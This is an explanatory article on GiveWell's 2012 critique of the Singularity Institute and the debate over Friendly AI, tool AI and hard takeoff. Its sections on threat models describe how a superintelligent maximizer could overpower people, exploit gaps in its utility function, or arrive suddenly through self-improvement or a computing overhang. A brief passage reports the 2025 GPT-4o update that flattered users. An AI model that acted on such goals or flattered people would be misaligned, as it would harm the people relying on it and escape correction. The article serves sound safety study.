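# GiveWell's 2012 evaluation of the Singularity Institute

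## The Singularity Institute, GiveWell and the evaluation of May 2012

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* is an essay that Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published on 11 May 2012. In it he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (SI), a small non-profit concerned with the danger from future machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky thought that the institute's plan would probably fail or prove irrelevant, that it might even increase the danger, and that the organization had done little to show it could do the job. The institute's leaders replied at length that summer. In early 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and some years later an organization that Karnofsky led gave it grants.

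### The two organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. "Singularity" means the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human ability. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed some of the institute's staff and published his notes. They told him their mission was to ensure that someone builds "Friendly" artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone builds the "Unfriendly" kind. "Friendly" here means that the machine's goals agree well enough with human values for its power to make the world better.

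The Singularity Institute was small. Its staff listed four full-time employees, with salaries from about $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000. A visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, and some fellows worked only for room and board. Total expenses were about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who therefore supplied between about a third and a half of it. GiveWell posted these as rough figures from a conversation.

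The staff divided their work into theory, academic publication and what they called evangelism. A central theoretical question was how to build a system that can keep modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his long series of online essays on rationality, into two books. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which made a small profit. The staff described all of this as groundwork for a team that would one day build a Friendly AI, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year.

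Luke Muehlhauser, who later dealt with Karnofsky for the institute, joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became Executive Director. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time in that post, lists dozens of articles on technological forecasting, the theory of an intelligence explosion and the cognitive science of rationality.

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looked for charities with strong evidence that their programs worked, chiefly in international aid, and steered donors to the few that met its standard. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria suits this approach because researchers can run trials of the nets, count how many reach households and estimate the cost of each life saved. The institute aimed to avert a catastrophe that had never happened, which nobody can test in a trial, and for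 years GiveWell treated it as outside its scope.

That reason no longer applied after 8 September 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, an arm of its research open to any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell explained that it had previously declared its areas of focus in advance, based on guesses about where the most promising charities would be. The announcement allocated 25% of the coming year's research time to Labs and 75% to international aid. Donors had committed $1 million to opportunities Labs might find. According to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and has since become Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving now hosts the announcement.

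### Two years of contact

Karnofsky had been looking at the institute well before Labs existed. Readers kept asking for his opinion, and he first gave it on 29 June 2010 in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He had by then read two blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and spoken with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but said he was open to changing his mind in either direction. When a commenter objected that GiveWell's standard methodology would never work for Friendly AI, he agreed and said he hoped to expand the kind of work GiveWell did. When another reader asked in January 2012 whether his position was the same, he still held it on every point.

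The February 2011 interview came about because Karnofsky was visiting the Bay Area and asked Vassar whom he should meet. Vassar sent him to Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program. According to his notes, Karnofsky told Murray and the others that he accepted many of their most controversial views. He agreed that Unfriendly AI was an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and that a Friendly AI would do astronomical good if it came first. But he doubted that this team's specific work would help bring it about.

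Karnofsky gave his own doubts little weight because he knew so little about AI research, and looked instead to people who should know more. Most of the famous ones ignored the institute, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with it for reasons similar to his. The staff said that they had no immediate plans for more funding, so recommending the institute to new donors was not yet under consideration. Karnofsky still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that it was, in stock analysts' terms, a "hold" or a "sell". The staff pointed him to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, who had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had concluded that none existed.

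Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky and Tallinn then exchanged e-mails from 12 May to 24 June, mostly about whether a very powerful system could confine itself to giving advice, but neither persuaded the other. A LessWrong post, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, reproduces Karnofsky's conclusion that they differed over philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and over how people would be likely to use AI, more than over computer science.

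In May 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he had long put his objections down to an inferior understanding of the subject, and that supporters of the institute had dismissed them as a layman's mistakes. After talking at length with supporters, and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues well, he now considered the objections highly relevant and had found nothing from the institute that clearly answered them. The 2012 essay argues the case on its merits, so readers can check the reasoning, whereas in 2011 he had mostly reported that experts seemed unpersuaded, which is weak evidence if the experts had never looked into the matter.

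### The argument in six steps

To argue against the institute's case on its merits, Karnofsky needed a summary of it. He knew of none more concise than a page on the institute's own site, so he wrote out his impression of what its people believed. The wording is therefore that of a critic, though one who had read most of what they had published. His summary runs roughly as follows.

1. There is some chance that within the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
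2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and will act to make the score as high as it can.
3. Its superior intelligence will let it reshape the world to raise that score, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. It is therefore crucial that the function agree reasonably well with what humans want. An AGI with such a function is Friendly and changes the world for the better. An Unfriendly one essentially wipes out humanity, or does something worse.
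5. Unless its makers take great care, the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a "Friendliness theory" that helps to make the first strong AGI Friendly. Whoever develops the theory can build the machine or can pass the theory on to others who are building one.

Many people now use "AGI" for a machine of roughly human ability. The first step requires a much more capable machine, and the later steps depend on that requirement.

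A utility function, an idea from decision theory, gives each outcome *o* a score U(*o*). If an agent takes an action *a*, each outcome follows with probability P(*o* | *a*). For each action open to it, the agent adds up P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all the outcomes, then takes the action with the largest total. The programmers' wishes affect this calculation only through U. If they leave something out of U, the agent has no reason to protect it and will give it up for the smallest gain in anything that U does reward. The standard example is a machine whose function counts only paperclips. Human bodies and cities contain material for more paperclips, so the machine would be a danger to people even though it bears them no malice. The fifth step relies on this reasoning to argue that a function that omits only a few of the things people care about could still end in disaster if a strong enough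 machine pursued it to the limit.

The argument also relies heavily on the idea of a hard takeoff, which is not in the list. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman machine intelligence that happens too fast for people to respond. When Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed it in 2011, both understood it as leaving humans no time to react, and Karnofsky described it as the overnight development of a super-powerful machine. Tallinn put its probability this century in double digits. He considered every form of it dangerous, because nobody could correct its course or reverse it afterwards. Karnofsky held that the institute's work would be relevant only if something of this kind occurred. The third and sixth steps show why. If machine ability rose slowly over decades, people could watch early systems go wrong, repair them and improve their theories, and the goals of the first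 strong AGI would matter much less.

Karnofsky noted that AGI might be too far off to matter yet, that it might be less powerful than the institute supposed, and that even an extremely powerful Unfriendly AGI might choose to negotiate with people instead of attacking them. As an analogy, he observed that humans would like to eliminate mosquitoes from at least parts of the planet but have not managed it, and might well prefer an honest bargain with them if mosquitoes could strike one. But others had already debated these points, and if they had been his only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to warrant investment.

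His own objection was to the second step, which he thought the institute simply assumed. He also objected to the hope of getting a theory right before any experiment could test it, and to the sudden jump to AGI. He did not claim to have refuted the argument, which he thought the institute had stated too vaguely for anyone to refute.

### The terms of the essay

Karnofsky posted the essay only on LessWrong, the community blog on rationality where many of the institute's supporters gathered. He kept it off GiveWell's blog because he thought everyone who would be interested would see it on LessWrong. He said that GiveWell as an organization stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, and that his colleagues agreed with it. But he took sole responsibility for the arguments, since his colleagues had not necessarily engaged with each of them.

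The essay also departed from GiveWell's usual practice by judging the general competence of the institute's people. GiveWell's standard criteria had let it be frank about charities without seeming to attack anyone, but they suit organizations that repeat activities already known to work. The institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky felt he had to make this judgment, and he admitted that some readers might find it personal or mean-spirited. He used only information that the institute had made public.

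Karnofsky said he had not written to hurt the institute, and he hoped for one of three outcomes. New arguments might persuade him that it was an outstanding place to give, in which case he would probably try to raise money for it. The institute might concede his points and become a better organization within a few years. Or it might fail to change, and supporters who found his objections valid would take their money elsewhere. He believed any of these would be good for the institute's mission, even if the last was bad for the institute. That holds only if readers judge the arguments well. If the objections had been wrong but persuasive, donors would have left a sound project, and Karnofsky addressed this risk only by hoping that readers would judge the objections on their merits.

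He also described what could change his mind. He could not promise to read every comment, but he promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of official reply. The institute had to mark the reply as authorized and clear it for public release, and its Executive Director or a majority of its board had to endorse it. After reading it, he might revise his view, agree to read more, or stop if the content wasted his time. A poor reply could lower his opinion of the institute, which gave its leaders a reason to choose their best material. Impressive new achievements or endorsements could also persuade him.

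Muehlhauser had responded before the essay appeared. Karnofsky sent him a draft and printed his comment at the top of the published version. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing". He put the passage on "tool" AI in the second group. Karnofsky used that term for a system that computes and displays options but doesn't carry any of them out. Muehlhauser said he was working on both kinds of problem.

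Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism of the organization's past and admitted a failure to explain, but he did not change his position on how AI should work. Karnofsky counted the comment significantly in the institute's favor, because people who recognize a problem are more likely to fix it. On the day of publication, Muehlhauser repeated the concession in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. The readers there were mostly the institute's own audience, and several praised Karnofsky warmly. One of them suggested that the institute hire someone like him.

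Yudkowsky published a fuller reply in June 2012, with contributions from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman, which dealt only with tool AI. On 10 July Muehlhauser published his own, which answered the whole essay point by point. Karnofsky answered both men in the comments on their posts, and in September he added a note about the replies to the top of his essay.

The evaluation left four questions in dispute:

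- Could anyone work out a theory of Friendly AI reliable enough to trust with an AGI, and would the theory still matter by the time AGI arrived?
- Had the institute overlooked a safer course in tool AI, as against an agent, which computes the best action and then carries it out?
- Did its record give donors reason to think that this organization, with these people, could do the work it had set itself?
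- Would someone who shared its mission do more for that mission by giving it money or by holding the money back?

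## Whether a theory of Friendly AI could succeed, and whether it would matter

The institute's plan could fail in two ways. Its theory of Friendliness might contain a mistake that nobody noticed until a machine was running on it, or the theory might be sound but have no bearing on the machines people built. Karnofsky gave each outcome a probability above 90%, the first in objection 1 of his essay and the second in objection 3. Objection 2 was his proposal to build AI as a tool.

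### The launch of an AGI that everyone believes is Friendly

Karnofsky presented objection 1 as a thought experiment in which the institute has achieved nearly everything it hoped for. It has built an AGI and has what it believes is an airtight formal argument that the AGI's utility function is Friendly. One hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then switches the AGI on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as that of an Unfriendly AGI.

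He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His reasoning rests on five premises:

- Once the AGI is running, nobody can stop it or correct it.
- Even a small error in its design will probably lead to catastrophe.
- Errors can enter the design at several separate points, some of which nobody has thought of.
- Nobody can test the theory by experiment before the launch that depends on it.
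- Complex plans usually fail when the people carrying them out get no feedback along the way.

The institute could hardly dispute the first two, since it used them to argue that an Unfriendly AGI would be so dangerous. For the third, Karnofsky described three kinds of error. The programmers might correctly write down the values they have in mind, but those values might prove catastrophic in a way they had not foreseen. A machine told to end all suffering could do so by killing everything that can suffer. Or the programmers might have good values in mind but translate them wrongly into mathematics. Or the utility function might be fine but the machine's model of the world wrong, perhaps because of a bad prior (the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence). He feared that this last error might stay hidden until the machine had greatly changed its surroundings.

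An agent of this type picks the action *a* with the largest value of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*. Bad or badly formalized values are errors in U, and a flawed world model is an error in P. Most of the institute's warnings concerned U, but an error in P can lead to an equally bad choice, as when a machine with perfect values gives everyone a drug that it wrongly believes is harmless.

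A design can be likely to fail even if no single error is likely. Suppose that ten independent parts must all be right, and that the designers have a 79% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.79^10, or about 9%. With twenty parts and an 89% chance for each, it is just under 10%. These numbers are only an illustration. Karnofsky gave no such breakdown, and errors in real projects are seldom independent.

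The 100 reviewers also help less than one might expect, because noticing that a definition of "Friendly" has left something out is much harder than confirming that each step of a proof follows from the one before. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, 100 of them will catch little more than one would.

### The comparison with cryptography

Karnofsky illustrated his worry by quoting a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a regular writer there who knew cryptography well. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, and that the proof or its definition of "safety" would turn out to be wrong. He said that this happened a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research on proof methods. He expected proofs of Friendliness to be harder and more prone to error, without decades to refine the methods. Karnofsky thought that this understated the risk, because Dai had not clearly separated bad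 values from badly formalized ones and had not mentioned the world model.

Dai pointed readers to *Provable Security in the Real World*, a review by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) that cites an attack he had found on the SSH protocol. The review says security proofs play an important role in designing and analysing cryptographic systems, but warns that protocols can be open to attacks that existing formal analyses do not cover.

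Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. An early formal analysis proposed variants of its encryption and proved them secure. Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* defines "secure" in such a proof by means of a game. An adversary submits pairs of messages, and a hidden bit *b*, chosen at random, determines whether the system encrypts the left or the right message of every pair. The adversary may also ask for the decryption of other ciphertexts, and finally outputs a guess *b*′ for *b*. The adversary's advantage is |Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1/2|, which is zero for blind guessing. A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has an advantage noticeably above zero.

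In 2009 researchers published an attack on SSH that this sort of definition did not cover. The definition treats decryption as one step, in which a whole ciphertext goes in and a message or an error comes out. A real SSH receiver first decrypts the start of a packet, reads the packet's length from it, and then waits for that many bytes. An attacker could send bytes a few at a time, see when the connection failed, and work out what length the receiver had read, which revealed part of a secret message. The earlier proof could be logically sound and still offer no protection against this attack, because it left out this step-by-step processing. Paterson and Watson responded with a new formal analysis that included it.

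In late 2015, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the Internet for *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* and found 130,980 servers running OpenSSH, a common version of the software, that were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack.

This supports Karnofsky's concern about the second kind of error, a faulty formalization. The security of an encrypted message is a narrow idea that mathematicians can define in a few lines, yet specialists still left out something important. Human values are much harder to formalize. The case also shows why proofs are useful, since researchers found the gap, improved the definition and proved a stronger result. Cryptographers can learn from such feedback because a broken protocol leaks only some data, but in Karnofsky's scenario the designers of an AGI get no second attempt.

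Cryptographers face opponents who look for holes on purpose, and the designers of a Friendly AGI might not, which weakens the comparison with cryptography. But a machine that searches an enormous number of plans for the one with the highest score could behave much like an attacker, even without hostile intent. It is likely to find any gap in its utility function, because plans that exploit the gap will often score best.

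The institute later said much the same about proofs in public. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) warns readers not to take "provable friendliness" for a 100% guarantee, and adds that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. MIRI argued that certainty is out of reach because nobody can be sure that a formal specification captures everything we care about or that the reasoning contains no errors. It considered Friendliness much harder to specify than security because the task involves a lot of philosophy, at which humans are "notoriously bad". By October 2013, both sides accepted that a proof could fail in the ways Dai had described and differed only on how likely that was.

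### How anyone could know the 90%

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) is mostly about tools, but near the end it turns to the 90% estimate. Yudkowsky was glad that Karnofsky saw how hard the problem was, but suspected he was picturing programmers who put all their effort into a careful proof and then discover that they have proved something irrelevant. If so, Yudkowsky said, 90% was too low, because most goals that look plausible at first glance, and that one could prove a machine would keep, would still kill everyone.

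He hoped for a more limited proof, that an AGI which rewrites its own code would keep its original goals. He said the machine might work with such a proof, but that having no proofs at all guaranteed disaster. He thought most of the safety had to come from choosing the right thing to prove.

Yudkowsky also hoped to build in a way of catching errors, as in his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, the programmers instruct the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and to act on that, rather than giving it a finished list of values. This might correct for mistakes in how the programmers described human values, but not for mistakes in how they described the process of working those values out.

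If Karnofsky had allowed for all this and still expected disaster, Yudkowsky asked, "What do you think you know and how do you think you know it?" He argued that human values are complex but that people want a finite number of things, and that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He thought the traps were deep and subtle but limited in number, and he did not see how Karnofsky could know in advance that a group of sane, intelligent people would miss one.

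The argument from finite complexity is weak, because a problem can be finite and still be too large for the people working on it. One commenter below the post pointed out that hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs together, and Chrome does not even modify itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and there were no penalty for a wrong guess. In Karnofsky's scenario the penalty is enormous, so Yudkowsky conceded most of what objection 1 needs. When a reader asked why he thought success was likely, Yudkowsky said his reasons were mostly that the problem is finite and that "you can recurse on it if you actually try". He accepted that this would sound more convincing to someone who could partly see how to do it than to someone who had to take his word.

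His question about how Karnofsky could know is a better one, because Karnofsky was making a claim about the best possible team, equipped with mathematics that nobody had yet invented. Karnofsky has a partial answer, since he was arguing from how untested plans usually turn out. Someone can likewise predict that a large new program will have bugs the first time it runs, without knowing where they are, because nearly all large new programs do.

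It is hard to decide which untested plans to count. In August 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a rocket-powered crane that its engineers could not test as a whole on Earth, and it worked the first time. But the engineers had tested the parts and understood the physics, and people designing the first AGI might have much less testing and theory to rely on. The general record of untested plans therefore gives good reason to expect failure, but it does not show whether the probability is 60%, 90% or 99%. Yudkowsky showed that Karnofsky's number was a guess, but not that it was too high.

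### Whether objection 1 needs a safer alternative

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and gave reasons it might be harder than Karnofsky thought. An AGI's values might change for the worse when it revised its ontology, its basic account of what the world contains. For example, if its programmers had defined its goal in terms of people and it later modeled the world as particles and fields, the goal might no longer refer to anything definite. Even the cleverest and most careful researchers might not be clever enough. Perhaps nobody was altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that would make them king of the universe. The idea of Friendly AI might also be incoherent. He wrote that the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but nothing proves that an agent can stably optimize the world according to a set of preferences.

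Muehlhauser was willing to say all this because he thought that objection 1, taken alone, did not count against the institute. If even the best theory would probably fail, then a theory can only reduce the risk, as the institute had always said. That is a criticism only if a safer option exists, and Karnofsky proposed tool AI as that option. Muehlhauser therefore said that objection 1 "punts" to objection 2, so both would fail if tool AI were no safer.

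The essay partly supports him. At the end of objection 1, Karnofsky says he has so far argued only that Friendliness theory can at best reduce risk to a limited degree, and he then turns directly to tool AI.

Karnofsky rejected the argument in the comments. Even if tool AI was no safer, he wrote, there might be safer approaches that the institute had not thought of, including some that only later tools and progress would make possible. He took the institute's warning that AGI could be dangerous to be a fairly common view. But the institute was also promoting one particular way of making AGI safe, which looked highly dangerous to him. Muehlhauser replied that a self-improving agent running on CEV was only one approach under consideration, and that working out the best approach was part of the job of the experts the institute wanted to hire.

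Muehlhauser was right that objection 1 cannot settle whether the team should launch its AGI without some view about the risk of holding back. Let *L* be the probability of disaster if the team launches, and *W* the probability if it holds back. The team should launch only if *L* is smaller than *W*. Objection 1 is only that *L* is above 0.9. But if a reckless rival is a week from finishing an AGI with no safeguards, *W* might be 0.99, and a launch with a 9% chance of success would be the better gamble.

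But *W* could be low even without tool AI: security measures might stop reckless launches, someone might invent a safer method, or AGI might be far enough away that waiting would do little harm. Objection 1 would be weaker, but not refuted, if tools turned out to be as dangerous as agents.

### Whether the theory would apply to real machines

After questioning whether the theory would be right, Karnofsky questioned in objection 3 whether anyone would have a use for it. He called the institute's scenario more "conjunctive" than it first appears. A conjunctive scenario needs several things to be true at once, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

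The assumption of a "discrete jump" to AGI troubled Karnofsky most. Computers already surpassed people at some tasks, and the list was growing steadily. He thought it unlikely that this growth would give way to a sudden leap to a machine that was better at everything, and he had seen no public argument that it would.

He had already raised another assumption in the 2011 telephone call, whose text he and Tallinn published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). He said some of the institute's work would apply only if the hard takeoff came from a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn agreed that the institute was not addressing some other forms of takeoff. For instance, a group of scientists who had copied their minds into computers might use their superhuman speed to build an AGI very quickly.

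If there was no sudden jump, Karnofsky expected specialized AI programs to become very powerful well before AGI arrived. These programs might improve people's ability to prepare for AGI so much that any earlier theory became useless, or change the world so much that the theory no longer applied. He expected this because he thought, as he had told Tallinn in their call, that people working with computers would surpass unaided people in any field before a computer did so alone. The study of intelligence is one such field, so the designers of the first AGI would probably have far better tools for thinking about it than anyone had in 2011. In the same call, he said the institute's work seemed like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

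Karnofsky argued that the theory might be unnecessary even if the jump did happen, because software developers often have no practical way to separate "intelligent" from "Friendly". As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, the IBM question-answering program that had played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. The test of intelligence for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was how much it helped people. If developers count a system as intelligent only when it does what they think good, a successful AGI may turn out Friendly without any special theory. He concluded that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals had a better than 90% chance of ending up "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant".

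Tallinn had answered an earlier version of this argument in the call. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said this made him think like a patient with a terminal disease. He compared the work to defusing a bomb, and said that although it might be too early to build safety tools, doing nothing was much worse.

Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined, or the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought it most likely that the concepts of Friendly and Unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but one that nobody present knew anything about, with a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way. He said people who know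 so little are not helping when they think up ideas for the squad, and should spend their energy on other important problems.

Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given what human intelligence had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He thought the burden of proof therefore lay with those who called the institute's work useless. That does not follow, because a great danger makes useful work more valuable but doesn't show that the institute's work was useful. Tallinn needed a reason to think that theory written in 2011 would still apply decades later, and he offered only his judgement that the chance was "very real".

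He did quote a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that weakens the Watson example. Bostrom observed that greater intelligence makes a dumb system safer but a smart one more dangerous. Watson and Siri could do little harm, and most of their mistakes came from a lack of ability, so making them more capable also made them behave better. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence about how a machine would behave if it were capable enough to pursue a goal its makers dislike.

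### Muehlhauser's case without a hard takeoff

Muehlhauser's main answer to objection 3 was that Karnofsky had misunderstood what the institute's experts would do. Their skill would include judging which research was likely to be made obsolete by future developments, so they would not blindly develop one theory and hope it stayed relevant. He granted that people understandably thought the institute's mission depended on a hard takeoff, given its name and how much Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He then set out a four-step case that does not depend on one.

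1. Machine intelligences will eventually perform most tasks. Software is easier to copy and modify than a person, which gives it an economic advantage even if it is no cleverer, and there is plenty of room for machines to become cleverer than the human brain.
2. Those machines will not necessarily do things people like. Most possible futures are ones that people would not value, and it is very hard to get an autonomous machine to do exactly what its makers want.
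3. People can do things now that make a good outcome more likely. They can study the risk, learn to build goal-directed systems safely, find ways to limit and control machines, and help developers to coordinate. They can also try to speed up the technologies that increase safety relative to the ones that reduce it.
4. They should start now. The research may take a long time, developers have strong incentives to build AI and weak ones to consider the risks to everyone else, AI may not be far away, and the change to a world run by machines may be fast when it comes.

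The last of these reasons does involve speed, but Muehlhauser pointed out that the speed could come from what he called a computing overhang as well as from a machine improving itself. The hardware needed to run an AGI might exist long before anyone writes the software, and computers would keep getting cheaper and more numerous in the meantime. Once someone wrote the program, there would be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies at once. Muehlhauser imagined the world going from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy the software.

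The longer the software is delayed, the larger the overhang. If, for example, the world's computers could run one copy today and their total capacity doubled every two years, a 20-year delay would allow ten doublings, enough for about 1,000 copies. Reaching 10 billion copies would take a little over 33 doublings, or about 66 years, unless the program needed so little computing power that many copies could already run at the start. Overhang still matters for objection 3 because hardware can improve smoothly while its effect on the world arrives all at once.

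The argument also needs all four steps to be true, but each has several independent supports, and together they make a good case that some people should work on the risks of AI. They give much less support to the theory Karnofsky was criticizing. He claimed that a particular idea about goals, worked out before anyone had an AGI to study, would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Muehlhauser defended a broader project, a team of experts on what mathematical designs mean for the things humans value, who would take up whatever research proved useful.

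Karnofsky agreed in the comments that several of his criticisms had less force if the institute's mission was that broad. But he thought the institute would then have to be more impressive to deserve support, because a donor can judge a narrow project by whether it produces what it promised, while supporting a broad one requires more trust in the organization as a whole. Muehlhauser had largely answered objection 3 as it applied to AI safety research in general, but his answer made the institute's own competence matter more.

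### The two estimates together

Karnofsky never combined his two estimates, but one can read them as successive conditional probabilities. Let *R* be the event that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals turns out to matter. Objection 3 puts P(*R*) below 0.1. Let *S* be the event that an AGI built according to the theory turns out well. The thought experiment in objection 1 already supposes that someone has built such a machine and launched it, which makes sense only in a world where the theory is relevant, so objection 1 can be read as putting P(*S* | *R*) below 0.1. Then

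P(*R* and *S*) = P(*R*) × P(*S* | *R*) < 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

On this reading, the theory has at most about a 1 in 100 chance of being both relevant and successful. The estimate would be lower if it included the chance that nobody ever completes the theory or builds an AGI with it, and higher if it included partial successes, such as a theory that fails as a blueprint but helps someone notice a dangerous design.

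The result depends heavily on two rough judgements. Putting each at 50% would give 1 in 4, while accepting objection 1 and putting the chance of relevance at 50% would give at most 1 in 20. Even 1 in 100 is not negligible when the survival of humanity is at stake, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

It does not follow that Karnofsky should have supported the work. By his estimates, the theory matters in at most 10 of 100 possible futures. If people launch an AGI built on it in all of those futures, at least 9 in every 10 launches end in disaster. Whether the theory does good or harm then depends on how many of those futures would have gone well without it. Karnofsky thought there were safer ways to proceed, so he expected that the institute's work would most likely make no difference, and that if it did make one, it would increase the risk of extinction.

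### Objection 3 in the light of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built an AGI in the 2012 sense, so nobody can yet say whether Karnofsky was right about the future he had in mind. But the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are capable enough to provide some evidence on whether "intelligent" comes to include "Friendly".

The way developers make chatbots partly supports his view. They first train a large neural network to predict text. The network then contains a great deal of knowledge, but it is awkward to use because it continues a passage when the user wanted an answer. In one widely used method, people then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second program learns from these choices to score answers as people would, and further training adjusts the first network so that its answers get higher scores. This makes the system more helpful, which is a large part of what customers mean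 when they call it intelligent. As with Siri, much of the work that makes the product useful also makes it do what people want.

They are not entirely the same work, though. Developers measure what a model can do separately from its alignment, the current word for how well its behavior matches what its developers and users intend. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw the update if ability automatically brought good behavior.

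The case is limited evidence against Karnofsky's 90% estimate, because flattery is a much narrower fault than a goal that conflicts with human values, and a model can flatter people without having any lasting goal of its own. It also supports his preference for experiment over theory. OpenAI saw how serious the problem was only after releasing the update to the public, and it could then restore the earlier version. The institute's plan, as he described it, allowed for no such feedback.

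No leading developer has announced a model that rests on a Friendliness theory in the institute's sense, one that makes a machine's goals right before anyone switches it on. The closest thing developers have to a utility function is a program that scores answers. They train it on examples instead of writing it by hand and proving things about it, and people correct its mistakes after they see them. A trained model consists of billions of automatically adjusted numbers, and nobody can simply read off what goals it has, if it has any. Karnofsky predicted that the sort of theory the institute was developing would most likely end up irrelevant. That prediction has held for the systems now in use, even though the companies that build them deal every day with the problem the theory was meant to solve.

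Some researchers still want mathematical guarantees of safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, summarizes one such proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proposal has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. The talk is skeptical of this approach because neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, so a proof that assumes exact numbers can reach conclusions that do not apply to the real program. Any model of the world is also limited because reality is partly unknown. Dai and Karnofsky raised similar doubts in 2012, when they worried that the proof, the definition of safety or the machine's picture of the world might be wrong.

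## What Karnofsky meant by a tool, an agent and an oracle

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer way to build an AGI. The institute's writers assumed an AGI would be an agent, whereas Karnofsky thought people should expect a tool by default. Both words have looser everyday meanings, and readers argued about exactly what he meant by them.

### Two programs with the same first step

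Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the existing data set D. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead explains the calculation in a form people can easily follow. It names A, describes what would probably happen along the way, and lists other actions that also score well on P.

Let the score *s*(*a*, D) be the value of P that the program predicts for an action *a* from the data D. Both programs find the action with the highest score. But the score is only a number in the computer's memory, and the tool has no instruction to make P large in the world. Karnofsky therefore considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything.

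Karnofsky's definition depends on how a program works inside, so observing its behavior isn't enough to apply it. He granted that one could fit a utility function to the behavior of Google Maps, as one can to any behavior. Even a falling rock perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it did and 0 to everything else. But Karnofsky meant a parameter that actually controls the program. His definition also doesn't depend on whose wishes the system serves. A driverless taxi that goes wherever its passenger asks is still an agent because it does the driving.

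Google Maps was Karnofsky's main example of a tool. It considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Suppose it finds routes to the airport that take 40 and 44 minutes, and displays the 40-minute one. The traveler sees that this route crosses a toll bridge, tells the program to avoid tolls, and gets the 44-minute route instead. The program's scores had left out tolls, which the traveler cared about. A car that drove itself by the same scores would have taken the toll bridge, but here the omission did no harm because the traveler saw the route before driving it.

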